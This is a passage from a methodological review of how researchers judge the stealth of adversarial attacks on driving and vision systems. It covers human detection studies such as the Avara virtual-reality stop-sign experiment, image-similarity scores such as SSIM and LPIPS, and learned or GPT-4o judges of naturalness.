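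The study goes only as far as the second step, whether people find something odd. The simulator's own driving function steered the car, not the software that the attack misleads, so viewers presumably saw strips of light but no swerve. Someone in a real car under attack would also notice it begin to drift, though perhaps too late to react.

### Avara: stop signs in virtual reality

Few studies have measured attention, judgement and takeovers in the same people. Garcia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, nobody had measured whether people can detect adversarial manipulations in realistic driving. In *Avara* (2024), Ma, Zhang and colleagues came close with a platform that put people in the driver's seat of a virtual car, tracked their eyes, and recorded when they took control.

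Participants wore a virtual reality headset with a built-in eye tracker and used hand-held controllers to brake, steer, accelerate or take over. The system costs under $2,000, while the team estimates that a conventional driving simulator costs $250,000 or more. The car drove itself at 30 mph through a suburb with three junctions, each with a stop sign. One sign was normal, one was dirty with harmless marks such as mud or paint, and one carried an adversarial attack. The car stopped for the normal and dirty signs and drove past the attacked one, as if the attack had worked.

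The attacked sign came in eight versions. One used the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, three used shadows of different strengths, two used faint digital noise, and the other two used the earlier attacks SLAP and FTE. The advertisement for the study mentioned only how easy it was to operate an automated car in virtual reality. All participants had a US driving licence, and none wore glasses, which can interfere with the eye tracker.

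| Measure | Dirty sign | Attacked sign |
|---|---|---|
| Average fixation, rescaled | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| How abnormal the sign looked, from 1 (normal) to 5 | 2.28 | 3.60 |
| Takeover measure | 0.16 | 0.69 |

A fixation is a period when the eyes rest on one spot. The team rescaled the raw fixation values to a common range and shifted them slightly to avoid zeros, so the figures are not in seconds and don't show that people looked at the attacked sign for more than twice as long. The order is probably right, though, and it agrees with the ratings. People who fixated longer also tended to rate the sign as more abnormal (a correlation of 0.56).

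The dirty sign makes this a better test than most. It shows that the attacks didn't pass for ordinary dirt, though Eykholt and colleagues' vandalism argument requires that they do. But the study used only one dirty sign, so the result depends on how dirty that sign was.

The takeover figures are harder to interpret because Ma and colleagues first define the measure as the share of participants who took over before the attacked sign, but later as the time of the takeover, negative if before the sign and positive if after. If 0.69 were a share, it would conflict with their separate count, in which 42% of participants took over at the attacked sign on their first drive.

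### The sign or the car?

In every main session, the normal sign came first, the dirty one second and the attacked one third. The car also behaved differently at the third sign, where it failed to stop. Any difference in how drivers responded to the dirty and attacked signs could therefore come from the signs' appearance, their order or the car's behavior.

The team chose this order after a pilot study in which the attacked sign came second. Many participants in the pilot were surprised when the car didn't stop, which made them more careful at the next sign. Putting the attacked sign last kept that surprise from affecting the dirty one. But the pilot also showed that people react to what the car does, so later takeovers may not have been entirely due to the sign. A better design would vary the order and include some runs in which the car ignores a clean sign and others in which it stops at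 an attacked one.

The car's settings give a rough idea of how large this problem might be. At 30 mph, with the simulator's standard braking, the car needs about nine metres to stop. If it brakes for a normal sign at the last possible moment, a driver would have only about 0.7 seconds to notice that it isn't braking for an attacked sign and take over, which is too little time for almost anyone. Takeovers well before the sign would then have to come from the sign itself, general distrust, or the habit of braking for any stop sign. The published counts don't show how many takeovers were that early.

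Some participants reacted to the sign. One described "a big black hole on a stop sign" and guessed that it was broken, and another slowed down to look at a sign in shadow. Both found the sign odd and acted without suspecting an attack. Others reacted to neither the sign nor the car. One person took over at every junction and said they could never fully trust an automated vehicle. The team treated such cases as outliers.

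The signs that looked strangest seem to have prompted the fewest takeovers. People gave SLAP and FTE the longest fixations and the highest ratings for abnormality, but only 52% took over for SLAP and 58% for FTE, compared with 70% for the digital noise and 81% for the shadows. If the researchers divided the signs evenly, only about 11 people saw each version per drive, so the difference between 52% and 58% is less than one person. The gap between SLAP and the shadows is larger, perhaps because people were more inclined to slow down when they couldn't see a sign clearly.

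These rates are also puzzling because they are all higher than the overall figure of 42%. If the groups were equal in size, the overall rate would be about 62% or more, whatever the missing rate for the sticker attack. The rates therefore fit the second drive, when 64% took over, much better than the first. If so, they come from people who had just learned about attacks. The comparison between these reactions and computed image-similarity scores may have the same problem.

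### What a lesson about attacks changed

After the first drive, the researchers explained what adversarial attacks are and how they can affect automated cars, and showed participants some attacked stop signs. Participants then drove the same route with a different attacked sign.

| | First drive | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Said that the car behaved oddly at the third junction | 57 of 91 (63%) | 75 of 89 (84%) |
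| Took over there | 37 (42%) | 57 (64%) |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the lesson made people more aware of attacks and more defensive as drivers. It probably did, but the size of the effect can't be measured from this study because no group drove twice without a lesson. Everyone had already seen the car run the third stop sign, and that alone may well have led some of them to take over the second time.

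The questionnaire gave participants an even more specific clue. After the first drive, it asked whether the car had behaved strangely at the first, second or third junction. During the lesson, it showed them a set of signs they might have met at the third junction and asked which one they remembered. So before the second drive, participants had good reason to expect trouble at the third junction, and the trouble did occur there. This perhaps makes it more surprising that 36% still didn't take over.

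The published results don't report whether takeovers at the normal and dirty signs also rose after the lesson, which would help to show what people learned. If they did, the lesson mainly made people more willing to take over, as in the picture studies where false alarms rose along with detections. If takeovers rose only at the attacked sign, people either got better at recognising attacks or remembered where the attack was.

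Even these figures show some gaps between the steps. On the first drive, 57 people said afterwards that the car had behaved oddly at the third junction, but only 37 took over there. At least 20 people therefore noticed a problem and did nothing, or noticed it too late. Even after the lesson, at least 18 did the same. One participant, who had just heard about such attacks, saw the shadow on the sign and thought "it's normal", which is a failure at the second step.

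The empty road may partly explain the inaction. The team left out other cars and pedestrians to avoid distressing participants with virtual accidents. With nobody at the junction, a driver could let the car run the stop sign without any risk, so takeovers might be more common on a busy road. But traffic would also compete for the driver's attention, so fewer people might look at the sign. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

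The sample raises further doubts. Ma and colleagues report 60 participants in the introduction and discussion, 89 in the description of recruitment, and 91 for the first drive, two of whom dropped out before the second. The takeover percentages are consistent with 89 participants, so that is probably the right number for them. Among these 89, 83 were between 18 and 35, none was over 45, and only 25 had any experience with automated vehicles. Older drivers, who may see less well or have more experience of damaged signs, could behave quite differently.

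In a second pilot study, participants had trouble making out the pattern on the attacked sign. They often began to brake when they saw its red colour and shape from a distance, then paid it little attention as they got closer. The team therefore brightened the light and slowed the car from 45 to 30 mph. This was reasonable for a platform that has to measure reactions to patterns, but it means the main results describe good viewing conditions. The pilot may be closer to what happens at dusk, when drivers recognise a stop sign by its outline and never study its surface.

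### Simulated drivers

Because studies with people are slow, researchers often add a simulated driver to their tests and count how many attacks it prevents. They have to choose what the simulated driver notices and how quickly it reacts, and these choices can determine the result.

Zhou and colleagues had their simulated driver intervene once the average change to the image passed a threshold. With the default threshold of 15%, their attack still caused a hazard in 82.6% of runs when the car's emergency braking was off. The success rate fell to 20.4% at a threshold of 1% and to zero at 0.5%. Raising the threshold above 1.5% made no difference. The study doesn't establish which threshold matches a real person, so it's unclear where in the range from zero to 82.6% the most realistic result lies. None of their volunteers took over for the fainter videos, which suggests that drivers are fairly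 insensitive, but this evidence only covers changes on a dashboard screen.

In a test of the attack on a real car driving towards a dummy vehicle, the collision warning came about 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before impact. A driver who took the usual 2.5 seconds to react to it would not have stopped in time.

*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) tests several reaction times instead of one, but still uses a simulated driver with fixed rules and thresholds. The paper acknowledges that this may not represent how people behave, or how much their reaction times vary, in an emergency. A simulated driver can show what would happen if a person reacted within a given time, but not whether that person would find a patch odd enough to react to.

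Driving simulators can test whether drivers notice an attack and take over. In *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions*, 50 people rode in a simulated robo-taxi with and without cyberattacks, but the study measured passengers' trust, not whether a driver would notice an altered object. *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems* (2025), by Li, Gao and colleagues, is closer to the question. They are studying Level 3 driving, varying the type of attack, the reliability of the system and whether drivers get an explanation, and measuring takeovers.

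Explanations could help most with the third step, where people see the marks but don't expect the car to fail. After the dirty-road video in the study by Zhang and colleagues, 34 of 43 participants wanted some form of alert and 20 wanted to know how the AI was making its decisions. But a car can only give such an alert if its software detects a problem, and a successful attack often makes the software produce a wrong answer with high confidence. Li and colleagues have reported only preliminary results, in which the benefit of explanations appeared to depend on the type of attack.

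## Can image-similarity scores stand in for human judgement?

Studies with drivers are slow and expensive, and even a simple rating study needs dozens of participants. A program can compare an altered picture with its original in a fraction of a second, so many researchers report an image-similarity score as evidence that their attack is stealthy. These scores predict fairly well whether people will spot faint noise spread over a digital picture. They do much worse on patches, stickers and painted cars, where a better score may have little or no relation to how people react.

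### What the scores measure

The main scores are "full-reference", which means they need both the original picture, x, and the altered one, x′. Below, N is the number of colour values in each picture.

The Lp distances measure the size of the change:

‖x′ − x‖ₚ = (Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

L1 adds up the absolute changes. Digital attacks are usually limited by the number of values changed (L0), the overall distance (L2) or the largest single change (L∞, or ε). Moving the same changes to a different part of the picture does not affect any of these distances, but people see noise much more easily on a plain wall than in a busy scene.

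Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared changes, and peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the result on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

MSE = (1/N) · Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

A higher PSNR means a closer match. PSNR and MSE carry the same information for a single picture, but not when averaged over many pictures. Two of the digital attacks that Liu and colleagues tested each had an average MSE of about 24.5, but their average PSNRs were 41.0 dB and 34.3 dB, probably because the first attack barely changed some pictures.

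The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two pictures and then averages over all the windows, as *R-LPIPS* (2023) describes. In each window, it looks at brightness, contrast and structure:

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

Here μₓ and μᵧ are the average brightness of the two windows, σₓ² and σᵧ² are their variances, and σₓᵧ is how closely their pixels vary together. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical pictures score 1. SSIM accounts for local texture but not for what the picture shows.

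LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) comes from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), which criticised PSNR and SSIM as "simple, shallow functions" that miss much of human perception. It runs both pictures through an image-recognition network and compares the network's internal responses. *Optical Flow for Video Super-Resolution* (2022) gives the formula:

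LPIPS = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) · Σ ‖wₗ ⊙ (F′ₗ − Fₗ)‖²

F′ₗ and Fₗ are the responses to the two pictures at layer l of the network, and the inner sum runs over every position in that layer, which is Hₗ high and Wₗ wide. The researchers fitted the weights wₗ to a large collection of human judgements about which pictures look alike. A lower value means a closer match, whereas a higher value means a closer match for PSNR and SSIM.

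For colour, *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) names CIEDE2000. This formula measures how different two colours look:

ΔE = √[(ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R]

ΔL, ΔC and ΔH are the differences in lightness, colourfulness and hue. The S terms adjust for people being more sensitive to some differences than others, and R is a correction that matters mainly for blues. CIEDE2000 compares one pair of colours at a time, so researchers usually average the scores over all the pixels, which again loses information about where the changes are.

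### Two changes with the same PSNR

Suppose a picture is mid-grey on average. One attacker covers 1% of it with a garish patch in which every pixel is 100 levels too light or too dark. Another makes the whole picture 10 levels brighter. Both changes give an MSE of 100, because the patch has a squared error of 10,000 over 1% of the picture and zero elsewhere, while the brightening has a squared error of 100 everywhere.

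| Score | Garish patch, 1% of picture | Whole picture 10 levels brighter |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | 100 | 100 |
| PSNR | 28.1 dB | 28.1 dB |
| Share of pixels changed (L0) | 1% | 100% |
| Average absolute change (from L1) | 1 | 10 |
| Largest change (L∞) | 100 | 10 |
| SSIM | about 0.98 | about 0.997 |
| Average CIEDE2000 | about 0.3 | about 3.7 |

Anyone would notice the patch, but few people would notice the extra brightness unless they saw the original beside it. MSE and PSNR give both changes the same score, and L0, L1 and average CIEDE2000 rate the patch as the smaller change. L∞ and SSIM correctly rate the patch as the larger change, although its SSIM of 0.98 would be considered excellent in a paper. That figure assumes an image 224 pixels wide, 11-pixel windows, and a patch pattern that has nothing in common with what it covers.

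Real patches show the same dilution. Dutta and Zhang calculated SSIM both for the whole picture and for the patch area alone, with patches covering 14% of the picture. Against one classifier, the loud "toaster"-type patch had an SSIM of 0.002 inside the patch area, or almost no similarity to the original, but 0.83 over the whole picture. LPIPS was 0.76 inside the patch area and 0.19 over the whole picture. *AEROBLADE* (2024) explains that LPIPS averages the differences over the full width and height, so the untouched area lowers the score.

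Small differences in a whole-picture score can therefore correspond to large differences in what people see. Dutta and Zhang's own patch had a whole-picture SSIM of 0.985, and their participants rarely spotted it. They nearly always spotted the patch of digital noise, which scored 0.94. The garish 1% patch in the example above would score about 0.98, almost the same as Dutta and Zhang's patch.

Calculating the scores over the patch area alone helps, but it doesn't always put the patches in the right order. SSIM was correctly higher for the new patch (0.90) than for the noise patch (0.81). But CLIPScore, which uses a network trained on pictures and captions, was slightly better for the noise patch (73.9 against 72.7). These figures come from pictures made to fool one of four classifiers, and the people in the study may have seen pictures made for another.

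### How well the scores match what students spotted

Liu and colleagues calculated 24 scores for the attacks in *Hide and Seek* and compared them with the rates at which students detected the attacks. They used a rank correlation, which measures how closely the order of the attacks by score matches their order by detection rate. Closer matches should be harder to spot. They have higher PSNR and SSIM, which should therefore correlate negatively with detection, and lower LPIPS and Lp distances, which should correlate positively.

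| Score | Side by side, all attacks | With samples, all attacks | No reference, all attacks | With samples, noise only | No reference, noise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | −0.82 | −0.59 | −0.48 | −0.80 | −0.75 |
| SSIM | −0.77 | −0.58 | −0.50 | −0.77 | −0.70 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| L2 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| L∞ | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

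All the main scores matched the students' judgements best when the students could see the original. This makes sense because a full-reference score also compares the two pictures. Without the original, students had to compare the picture with their idea of a normal one, which is not part of any of these scores. Eleven of the 24 scores had a correlation stronger than 0.7 in the side-by-side test, but none did in the other two tests when Liu and colleagues included all the attacks.

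The photo filter is the clearest example of similarity scores disagreeing with human judgement. It had the worst average PSNR of any attack, at 12.6 dB, compared with 19.0 dB for a square patch. Yet students who had no original to look at let most of the filtered pictures pass and caught nearly every square. The filter also scored slightly worse than the square on LPIPS (0.083 against 0.072). The filter does change the image a great deal, as both scores reflect, but that didn't make most of the pictures look suspicious.

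For noise, the correlations stayed strong even without the original. Liu and colleagues conclude that some scores could replace a user study for attacks that spread noise over the whole picture, but not for other kinds. The near-zero result for L∞ is weaker evidence against that score than it seems. Most of the noise attacks were limited to changing any pixel by at most 8 levels, so their L∞ values barely differed, which makes a correlation hard to detect.

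If each of the study's 23 attack settings counts as one point, a correlation of 0.48 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.75, so small differences between scores mean little. The correlations were weak within patches and within whole-picture transformations, but each group had only five or six attacks.

Even a metric that ranks attacks well doesn't establish what score an attack needs to go unnoticed. The noise attacks designed to fool an untampered model had SSIM values from 0.928 to 0.996, yet students spotted them in 62% of side-by-side pairs. Liu and colleagues warn that only an extremely close match is likely to be stealthy in practice, and that even the usual limit of 8 levels seems too loose.

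Two studies from 2019 disagree about how far to trust the scores for digital changes. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* collected people's ratings of adversarial pictures and found Lp distances unsuitable but image-quality scores a "solid alternative". *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* tested people on small changes, of the kind an inspector would have to catch, and cautioned against SSIM and neural-network features as well as Lp distances. The range of changes each study tested could explain the disagreement, because a score can separate faint noise from heavy noise more easily than it can rank several faint changes.

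### When the attack changes colours or redraws the picture

*SCOOTER* tested digital attacks that recolour or redraw a picture instead of adding noise, and compared 15 full-reference scores with people's ratings of individual pictures. The best was TOPIQ, a learned score, but its correlation with the ratings rarely exceeded 0.3 and was near zero for three of the six attacks. Full-reference scores such as PSNR therefore match people's ratings poorly even for digital pictures when the change is not added noise, although an exact original was always available in these tests.

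The same study tried the Fréchet distance, which compares a set of altered pictures with a set of real ones instead of comparing each picture with its original. A smaller distance should mean more realistic pictures. The distances ranked the six attacks in exactly the reverse order of people's ratings. The recolouring attack that people found most obvious had the smallest distance, 147, and the subtlest attack had the largest, 1,865.

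Part of the reason may be the difference in the number of pictures. The obvious attack worked on about 2,700 of the 2,966 originals and the subtle one on only about 240, and a small set can't represent the variety of a large one. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* also warns that this kind of score is sensitive to sample size. If sample size is part of the reason, an attack can get a better "realism" score partly by fooling the classifier more often.

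### Simulated and real cars

Li and colleagues tested the scores on physical attacks, using people's ratings of how natural the painted cars in PAN looked. They also took 504 pictures of real scenes, from several angles and against three backgrounds, and collected ratings for those in the same way. The table gives the rank correlations. E-LPIPS is a version of LPIPS that randomly transforms the pictures first, to make it harder for adversarial patterns to disrupt.

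| Score | Simulated cars | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| SSIM | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| LPIPS | 0.11 | −0.27 |
| E-LPIPS | 0.40 | −0.38 |

SSIM did best of these four on the simulated cars, but its correlation of 0.46 means it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in how people ranked the pictures.

Some of that may come from the size of the car in the picture. Distant cars got better ratings, and they also take up fewer pixels, so the same paint job changes less of the picture, which raises its SSIM. SSIM could therefore partly follow the ratings without measuring anything about the pattern. Li and colleagues averaged their results over the different versions of the car, so they may have calculated a separate correlation for each version. If they did, the 0.46 mostly reflects how well SSIM follows the ratings as the viewpoint changes, and is little evidence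 of whether SSIM is higher for attacks that look more natural.

LPIPS is a distance, so a version that matched human judgement perfectly would have a correlation of −1 with naturalness, unless the researchers reversed the scores first. Li and colleagues mark higher correlations as better and call E-LPIPS the second-best existing method on the simulated cars, so they evidently treat a positive correlation as agreement. They don't say in their tables whether they reversed the distances. If they did, LPIPS scores agreed slightly with human ratings of the simulated cars and disagreed with ratings of the photographs. If they didn't, the reverse is true.

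The relationship between naturalness ratings and both LPIPS and E-LPIPS reversed between the simulator and the photographs, and the change was large for E-LPIPS. A researcher using either score on new pictures therefore wouldn't know whether a lower value meant a more natural car. Li and colleagues advise against using SSIM or LPIPS to measure the naturalness of physical attacks, though they suggest SSIM as a fallback for people who can't use the predictor they trained on human ratings.

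### Stop signs in virtual reality

In *Avara*, Ma and colleagues compared four scores with how drivers responded to attacked stop signs. The scores were L1, L2, average structural similarity (ASS), which is a form of SSIM, and perturbation sensitivity distance (PSD). PSD gives more weight to changes in smooth parts of the picture, where people would see them more easily.

| Score | Time spent looking at the sign | Takeover measure | How abnormal the sign looked |
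|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | −0.11 | 0.43 | −0.25 |
| L2 | 0.36 | −0.18 | −0.39 |
| ASS | 0.14 | 0.13 | −0.54 |
| PSD | 0.29 | −0.02 | −0.36 |

L1, L2 and PSD are distances, so they should rise as a sign looks more abnormal, but all three fell. L2 rose with gaze, even though people who looked at a sign longer generally rated it as more abnormal. ASS has the strongest result, −0.54, which is in the expected direction if a higher value means a closer match to the normal sign.

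The takeover column is hard to interpret because it could measure the share of drivers who took over or the time at which they did. The 0.43 for L1 means that larger changes led to more takeovers if the column measures the share, and to later takeovers if it measures the time.

If the correlations are across the eight attacked signs, a correlation would have to reach about 0.74 in either direction to be unlikely to arise by chance, and none of the twelve is that strong. Ma and colleagues conclude that the usual scores don't capture what drivers perceive, but they also call L2 more relevant than the others. Their data don't support choosing any of the four scores. The data also don't rule out a moderate relationship between the scores and what drivers perceive, because eight signs are too few to detect one.

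### Why physical artifacts are harder to score

The most basic problem is getting a reference picture that lines up with the attacked one. A digital attacker has the original file, and every pixel of the altered picture lines up with it. But someone who photographs a clean sign and then an attacked one gets two pictures with slightly different framing, light and focus. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight shift or rotation, which people can hardly see, can produce a large Lp distance.

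In an extreme case, shifting a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel changes every pixel value by 255. The PSNR falls to 0 dB, the lowest possible, although the picture looks the same. Li and colleagues say that an exact reference is hard to get in the physical world, and they treat naturalness as something to assess without one.

Researchers can avoid the problem by calculating the score on the digital design before printing it. But the score then applies only to the file, and the printed object may look different because of colour errors, glossy paper or visible edges.

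Physical changes also tend to be local, so a score for the whole picture falls as the patch gets bigger or the camera gets closer, even if the design stays the same. Cropping to the patch avoids this, but an ordinary sticker covers the surface just as thoroughly as an adversarial one. Both would therefore get a very low SSIM, and the score wouldn't show which one a passer-by would find odd.

*Adversarial Wear and Tear* shows how this affects an attack that imitates ordinary damage. Its researchers increased the strength of the imitation damage until the attack worked on about 98% of their test pictures, and used SSIM "as a proxy for realism". But they calculated SSIM against a clean sign, and real rust would lower it too. The score can show that a sign looks more damaged than before, but not whether the damage looks real. The ratings they collected from people are better evidence of that.

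Scores based on neural networks have a further weakness, because adversarial patterns are designed to disrupt such networks' internal responses. Li and colleagues suggest this is why LPIPS did badly in their tests. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found that imperceptible changes to a picture often reverse a similarity score's result without changing people's opinion. A bad LPIPS score for a painted car might therefore partly reflect how strongly the paint affects neural networks.

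Similarity scores can also be biased in the attacker's favour. If a researcher designs an attack to minimise LPIPS, a low LPIPS score shows that the optimisation worked, and perhaps little more. Dutta and Zhang handled this better by designing their patch with a sensitivity-weighted distance, then reporting several other scores and testing the patch on people.

### Recent papers still rely on them

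Researchers have known about these problems for years. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* looked at 32 papers and found that 27, each with over 100 citations, used Lp distances. About half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the distances matched human perception.

The habit of using a score in place of human judgement has since moved from Lp distances to other measures. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on vision systems, defines imperceptibility as how hard it is for people to detect a change, then lists PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS as ways to evaluate it. It treats human studies, which measure detection directly, as optional, noting that they are "sometimes conducted" because the scores don't always match what people see.

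In October 2026, *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* reported nine scores as evidence of stealth, including PSNR, LPIPS and multi-scale SSIM. It acknowledges that scores can disagree about adversarial pictures and that an attacker can optimise against them, and argues that no single score should dominate.

Reporting nine scores protects against picking the most flattering one, but it adds less evidence than nine independent scores would, because the scores overlap. In *Hide and Seek*, most of the 17 less common scores correlated at more than 0.8 with MSE, PSNR or SSIM. Six of the nine scores in the 2026 paper compare each picture with its original, so they would all count a harmless photo filter as a change.

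### What the scores are still good for

For faint noise over a whole digital picture, PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS are a reasonable way to rank attacks before testing the best ones on people. They are also useful for comparing versions of one design in the same scene, such as patches with different stealth weights. Because the view, object and reference stay the same, the score mainly reflects how far each version departs from the original. Researchers should still check that people agree with the ranking, because a change can take a design further from the original yet make it look more ordinary.

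The Lp distances can also describe what kind of change an attack makes. In tests by Liu and colleagues, noise attacks changed nearly every pixel slightly, while patches changed 6% of pixels on average, but by much more. With both L0 and L∞, readers could tell whether an attack makes faint changes across the whole image or strong changes in a small area, which they can't tell from PSNR alone.

A very close match between the original and altered images inside the changed area is fair evidence that people won't see a digital change, as Dutta and Zhang's patch suggests. A poor match shows that the attack has changed the picture, but people may still find the result ordinary. For most physical artifacts, researchers can expect only a poor match.

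## Can an AI model judge stealth in place of people?

Similarity scores such as SSIM and LPIPS need an exact original, and they measure how much a picture has changed, not how odd it looks. An AI model can score a picture without the original, which is closer to what a passer-by does, and it costs far less than a rating study. Some researchers train a network on existing human ratings, and others ask a general-purpose model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o to score the picture.

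Either kind of judge can agree well with people about familiar attacks, but the agreement weakens on new ones. A high score is also weaker evidence of stealth if the researchers designed the attack to get it.

### DPA, a judge trained on ratings

Li and colleagues trained a predictor called Dual Prior Alignment (DPA) on the naturalness ratings and eye-tracking records in PAN. It scores a picture in four steps:

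1. An image-recognition network called ResNet-50 turns the picture x into a list of 1,000 numbers, f(x).
2. DPA compares this list with five others of the same length, one for each rating from 1 to 5. These "prototypes", z₁ to z₅, start out random, and training adjusts them until each one represents its rating level. They stand in for the vague standards that participants said they had formed for each level.
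3. The cosine of the angle between two lists measures how similar they are, from −1 to 1. DPA turns the five cosines into probabilities that add up to 1, using p_ℓ = exp(cos(f(x), z_ℓ)) / Σⱼ exp(cos(f(x), zⱼ)).
4. The final score is the average rating that these probabilities imply, ŷ = p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅. For example, probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 give a score of 2.7.

Because a cosine is always between −1 and 1, the formula never gives any level a probability above about 0.65, and the score always falls between about 1.9 and 4.1. This doesn't matter for ranking pictures, but DPA could not give a 1 to a car that everyone rated 1.

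Training adjusts the network and the prototypes to make this total as small as possible:

(ŷ − y)² + 8 · Σ p_ℓ log(p_ℓ / r_ℓ) + 3 · ‖A − S‖²

Here y is the picture's mean opinion score, so the first term is small when DPA predicts the average correctly. The middle term compares the probabilities with r_ℓ, the share of people who gave each rating. It trains the network to distinguish a picture that everyone rated 3 from one that half the people rated 1 and half rated 5, even though both average 3.

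The last term compares A, a map of the areas that most influenced the network's prediction, with S, a map of where people looked. Li and colleagues added it because networks trained only on ratings tended to base their predictions on irrelevant details in the background.

The table gives DPA's rank correlation with people's ratings, next to eight general picture-quality predictors that the team retrained on PAN.

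| Method | Simulated cars | Car versions left out of training | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| HyperIQA | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| RankIQA | 0.72 | 0.29 | −0.13 |
| MANIQA | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| WaDIQaM | 0.70 | 0.32 | −0.14 |
| ResNet-50 alone | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| DBCNN | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Paq2Piq | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| BRISQUE | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
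| SSIM (no training) | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.36 |

Most of the benefit on the simulated cars comes from the ratings, not from DPA's design. Without training on PAN, the best of the eight predictors reached only 0.27, while a plain ResNet-50 trained on it reached 0.69. DPA's lead over HyperIQA is small enough that it could be chance on a test set of about 270 pictures. Training DPA on people's gaze made it rely on the parts of the picture that people looked at, with a similarity to their gaze of 0.72 compared with 0.21 for ResNet-50 alone, but the gaze term on its own raised the rank correlation by only 0.02.

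### New attacks and real photographs

The 0.75 measures how well DPA judges attacks that were also in its training data. Li and colleagues trained it on 80% of the pictures and tested it on 10%, so the training pictures almost certainly showed every paint job from other angles and distances.

To find out how DPA handles an unfamiliar attack, Li and colleagues trained it on six of the seven versions of the car and had it score the seventh. They did this for each version in turn, then pooled the scores. The rank correlation fell to 0.55. SSIM, which needs no training, was not much lower at 0.46, although the team may have calculated that figure differently.

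On photographs the correlation was 0.43, so DPA accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in how people ranked the pictures. These photographs are also more like the simulator's images than the word "real" suggests. Painting actual cars was too expensive, so the team stuck printed patterns on a toy vehicle and photographed it with a phone in three places in their lab.

These figures look better when compared with a single human rater. PAN's raters agreed only weakly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.34. If that figure describes single ratings, one extra person's ratings would correlate at only about 0.5 with the average of ten others. By this rough comparison, DPA predicts the group's average rating better than one more participant would for familiar attacks, and about as well for unfamiliar ones. But one participant would be too few to support a published claim of stealth.

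DPA was trained only on pictures of cars, so researchers who want to use it on road signs, T-shirts or patches would first have to collect human ratings for that kind of object, including ordinary examples. They could then compare DPA's ranking with those ratings. A few dozen pictures might be enough to show that DPA fails, but confirming that it works would take more.

### Asking GPT-4o

A general-purpose model needs no training on ratings, so it might work better on new kinds of object. Xie and colleagues tested one, GPT-4o, while developing their car camouflage, UYE ("Unnoticed Yet Effective"). They rendered camouflaged cars in 100 randomly chosen conditions, had 20 volunteers rate how natural they looked, and showed GPT-4o the same images.

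The researchers tried four prompts. The plain prompt had no special instructions. Another told the model to find the object, describe it and then score it. A third gave worked examples of scored pictures. The full prompt combined the steps and the examples. They ran each prompt three times and averaged the scores.

| Camouflage | People (rank) | GPT-4o, plain prompt (rank) | GPT-4o, full prompt (rank) |
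|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matched to the background | 6.35 (1) | 6.50 (4) | 6.76 (1) |
| LAP | 5.38 (2) | 7.34 (1) | 6.08 (2) |
| NAP | 5.37 (3) | 6.39 (5) | 5.31 (4) |
| TPA | 4.42 (4) | 6.75 (3) | 5.92 (3) |
| FCA | 3.13 (5) | 5.10 (6) | 4.59 (5) |
| TCEGA | 2.26 (6) | 6.82 (2) | 4.50 (6) |
| CAMOU | 1.65 (7) | 4.68 (7) | 3.59 (7) |
| Linear correlation with people | | 0.60 | 0.93 |

The steps alone gave a correlation of 0.67 and the examples alone 0.72. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o ranked TCEGA second, although people ranked it second to last. With the full prompt, GPT-4o's ranking differed from people's only in the order of NAP and TPA. This difference matters because NAP was designed to look natural, whereas TPA is mainly a way to make attacks stronger. People rated NAP almost a point higher than TPA, but GPT-4o rated it 0.6 points lower.

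The correlation of 0.93 is based on only seven averages, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.99. Xie and colleagues also chose the best of four prompts using the same images and ratings they used to evaluate it, which tends to inflate the result. People and the model may have agreed partly because the volunteers' questionnaire and the model's prompt gave similar instructions.

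Correlation also doesn't measure whether GPT-4o's scores are higher or lower than people's overall. With the full prompt, GPT-4o's scores average 5.2, compared with 4.1 for people, and the gap is widest for the least natural designs. For example, people gave CAMOU 1.65, while GPT-4o gave it 3.59. A paper that reported only GPT-4o's score would therefore overstate how natural CAMOU looks to people.

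The 0.93 isn't comparable with DPA's 0.75 either. DPA had to rank individual pictures, while GPT-4o had to get the average for each method right, which is easier because errors on single pictures partly cancel out.

Xie and colleagues report a second test later in the paper, in which people and GPT-4o both rated nine camouflages, including UYE. The linear correlation between their ratings, calculated from the published averages, is 0.76, and the rank correlation is 0.63. GPT-4o put NAP third and FCA last, while people put them seventh and fifth.

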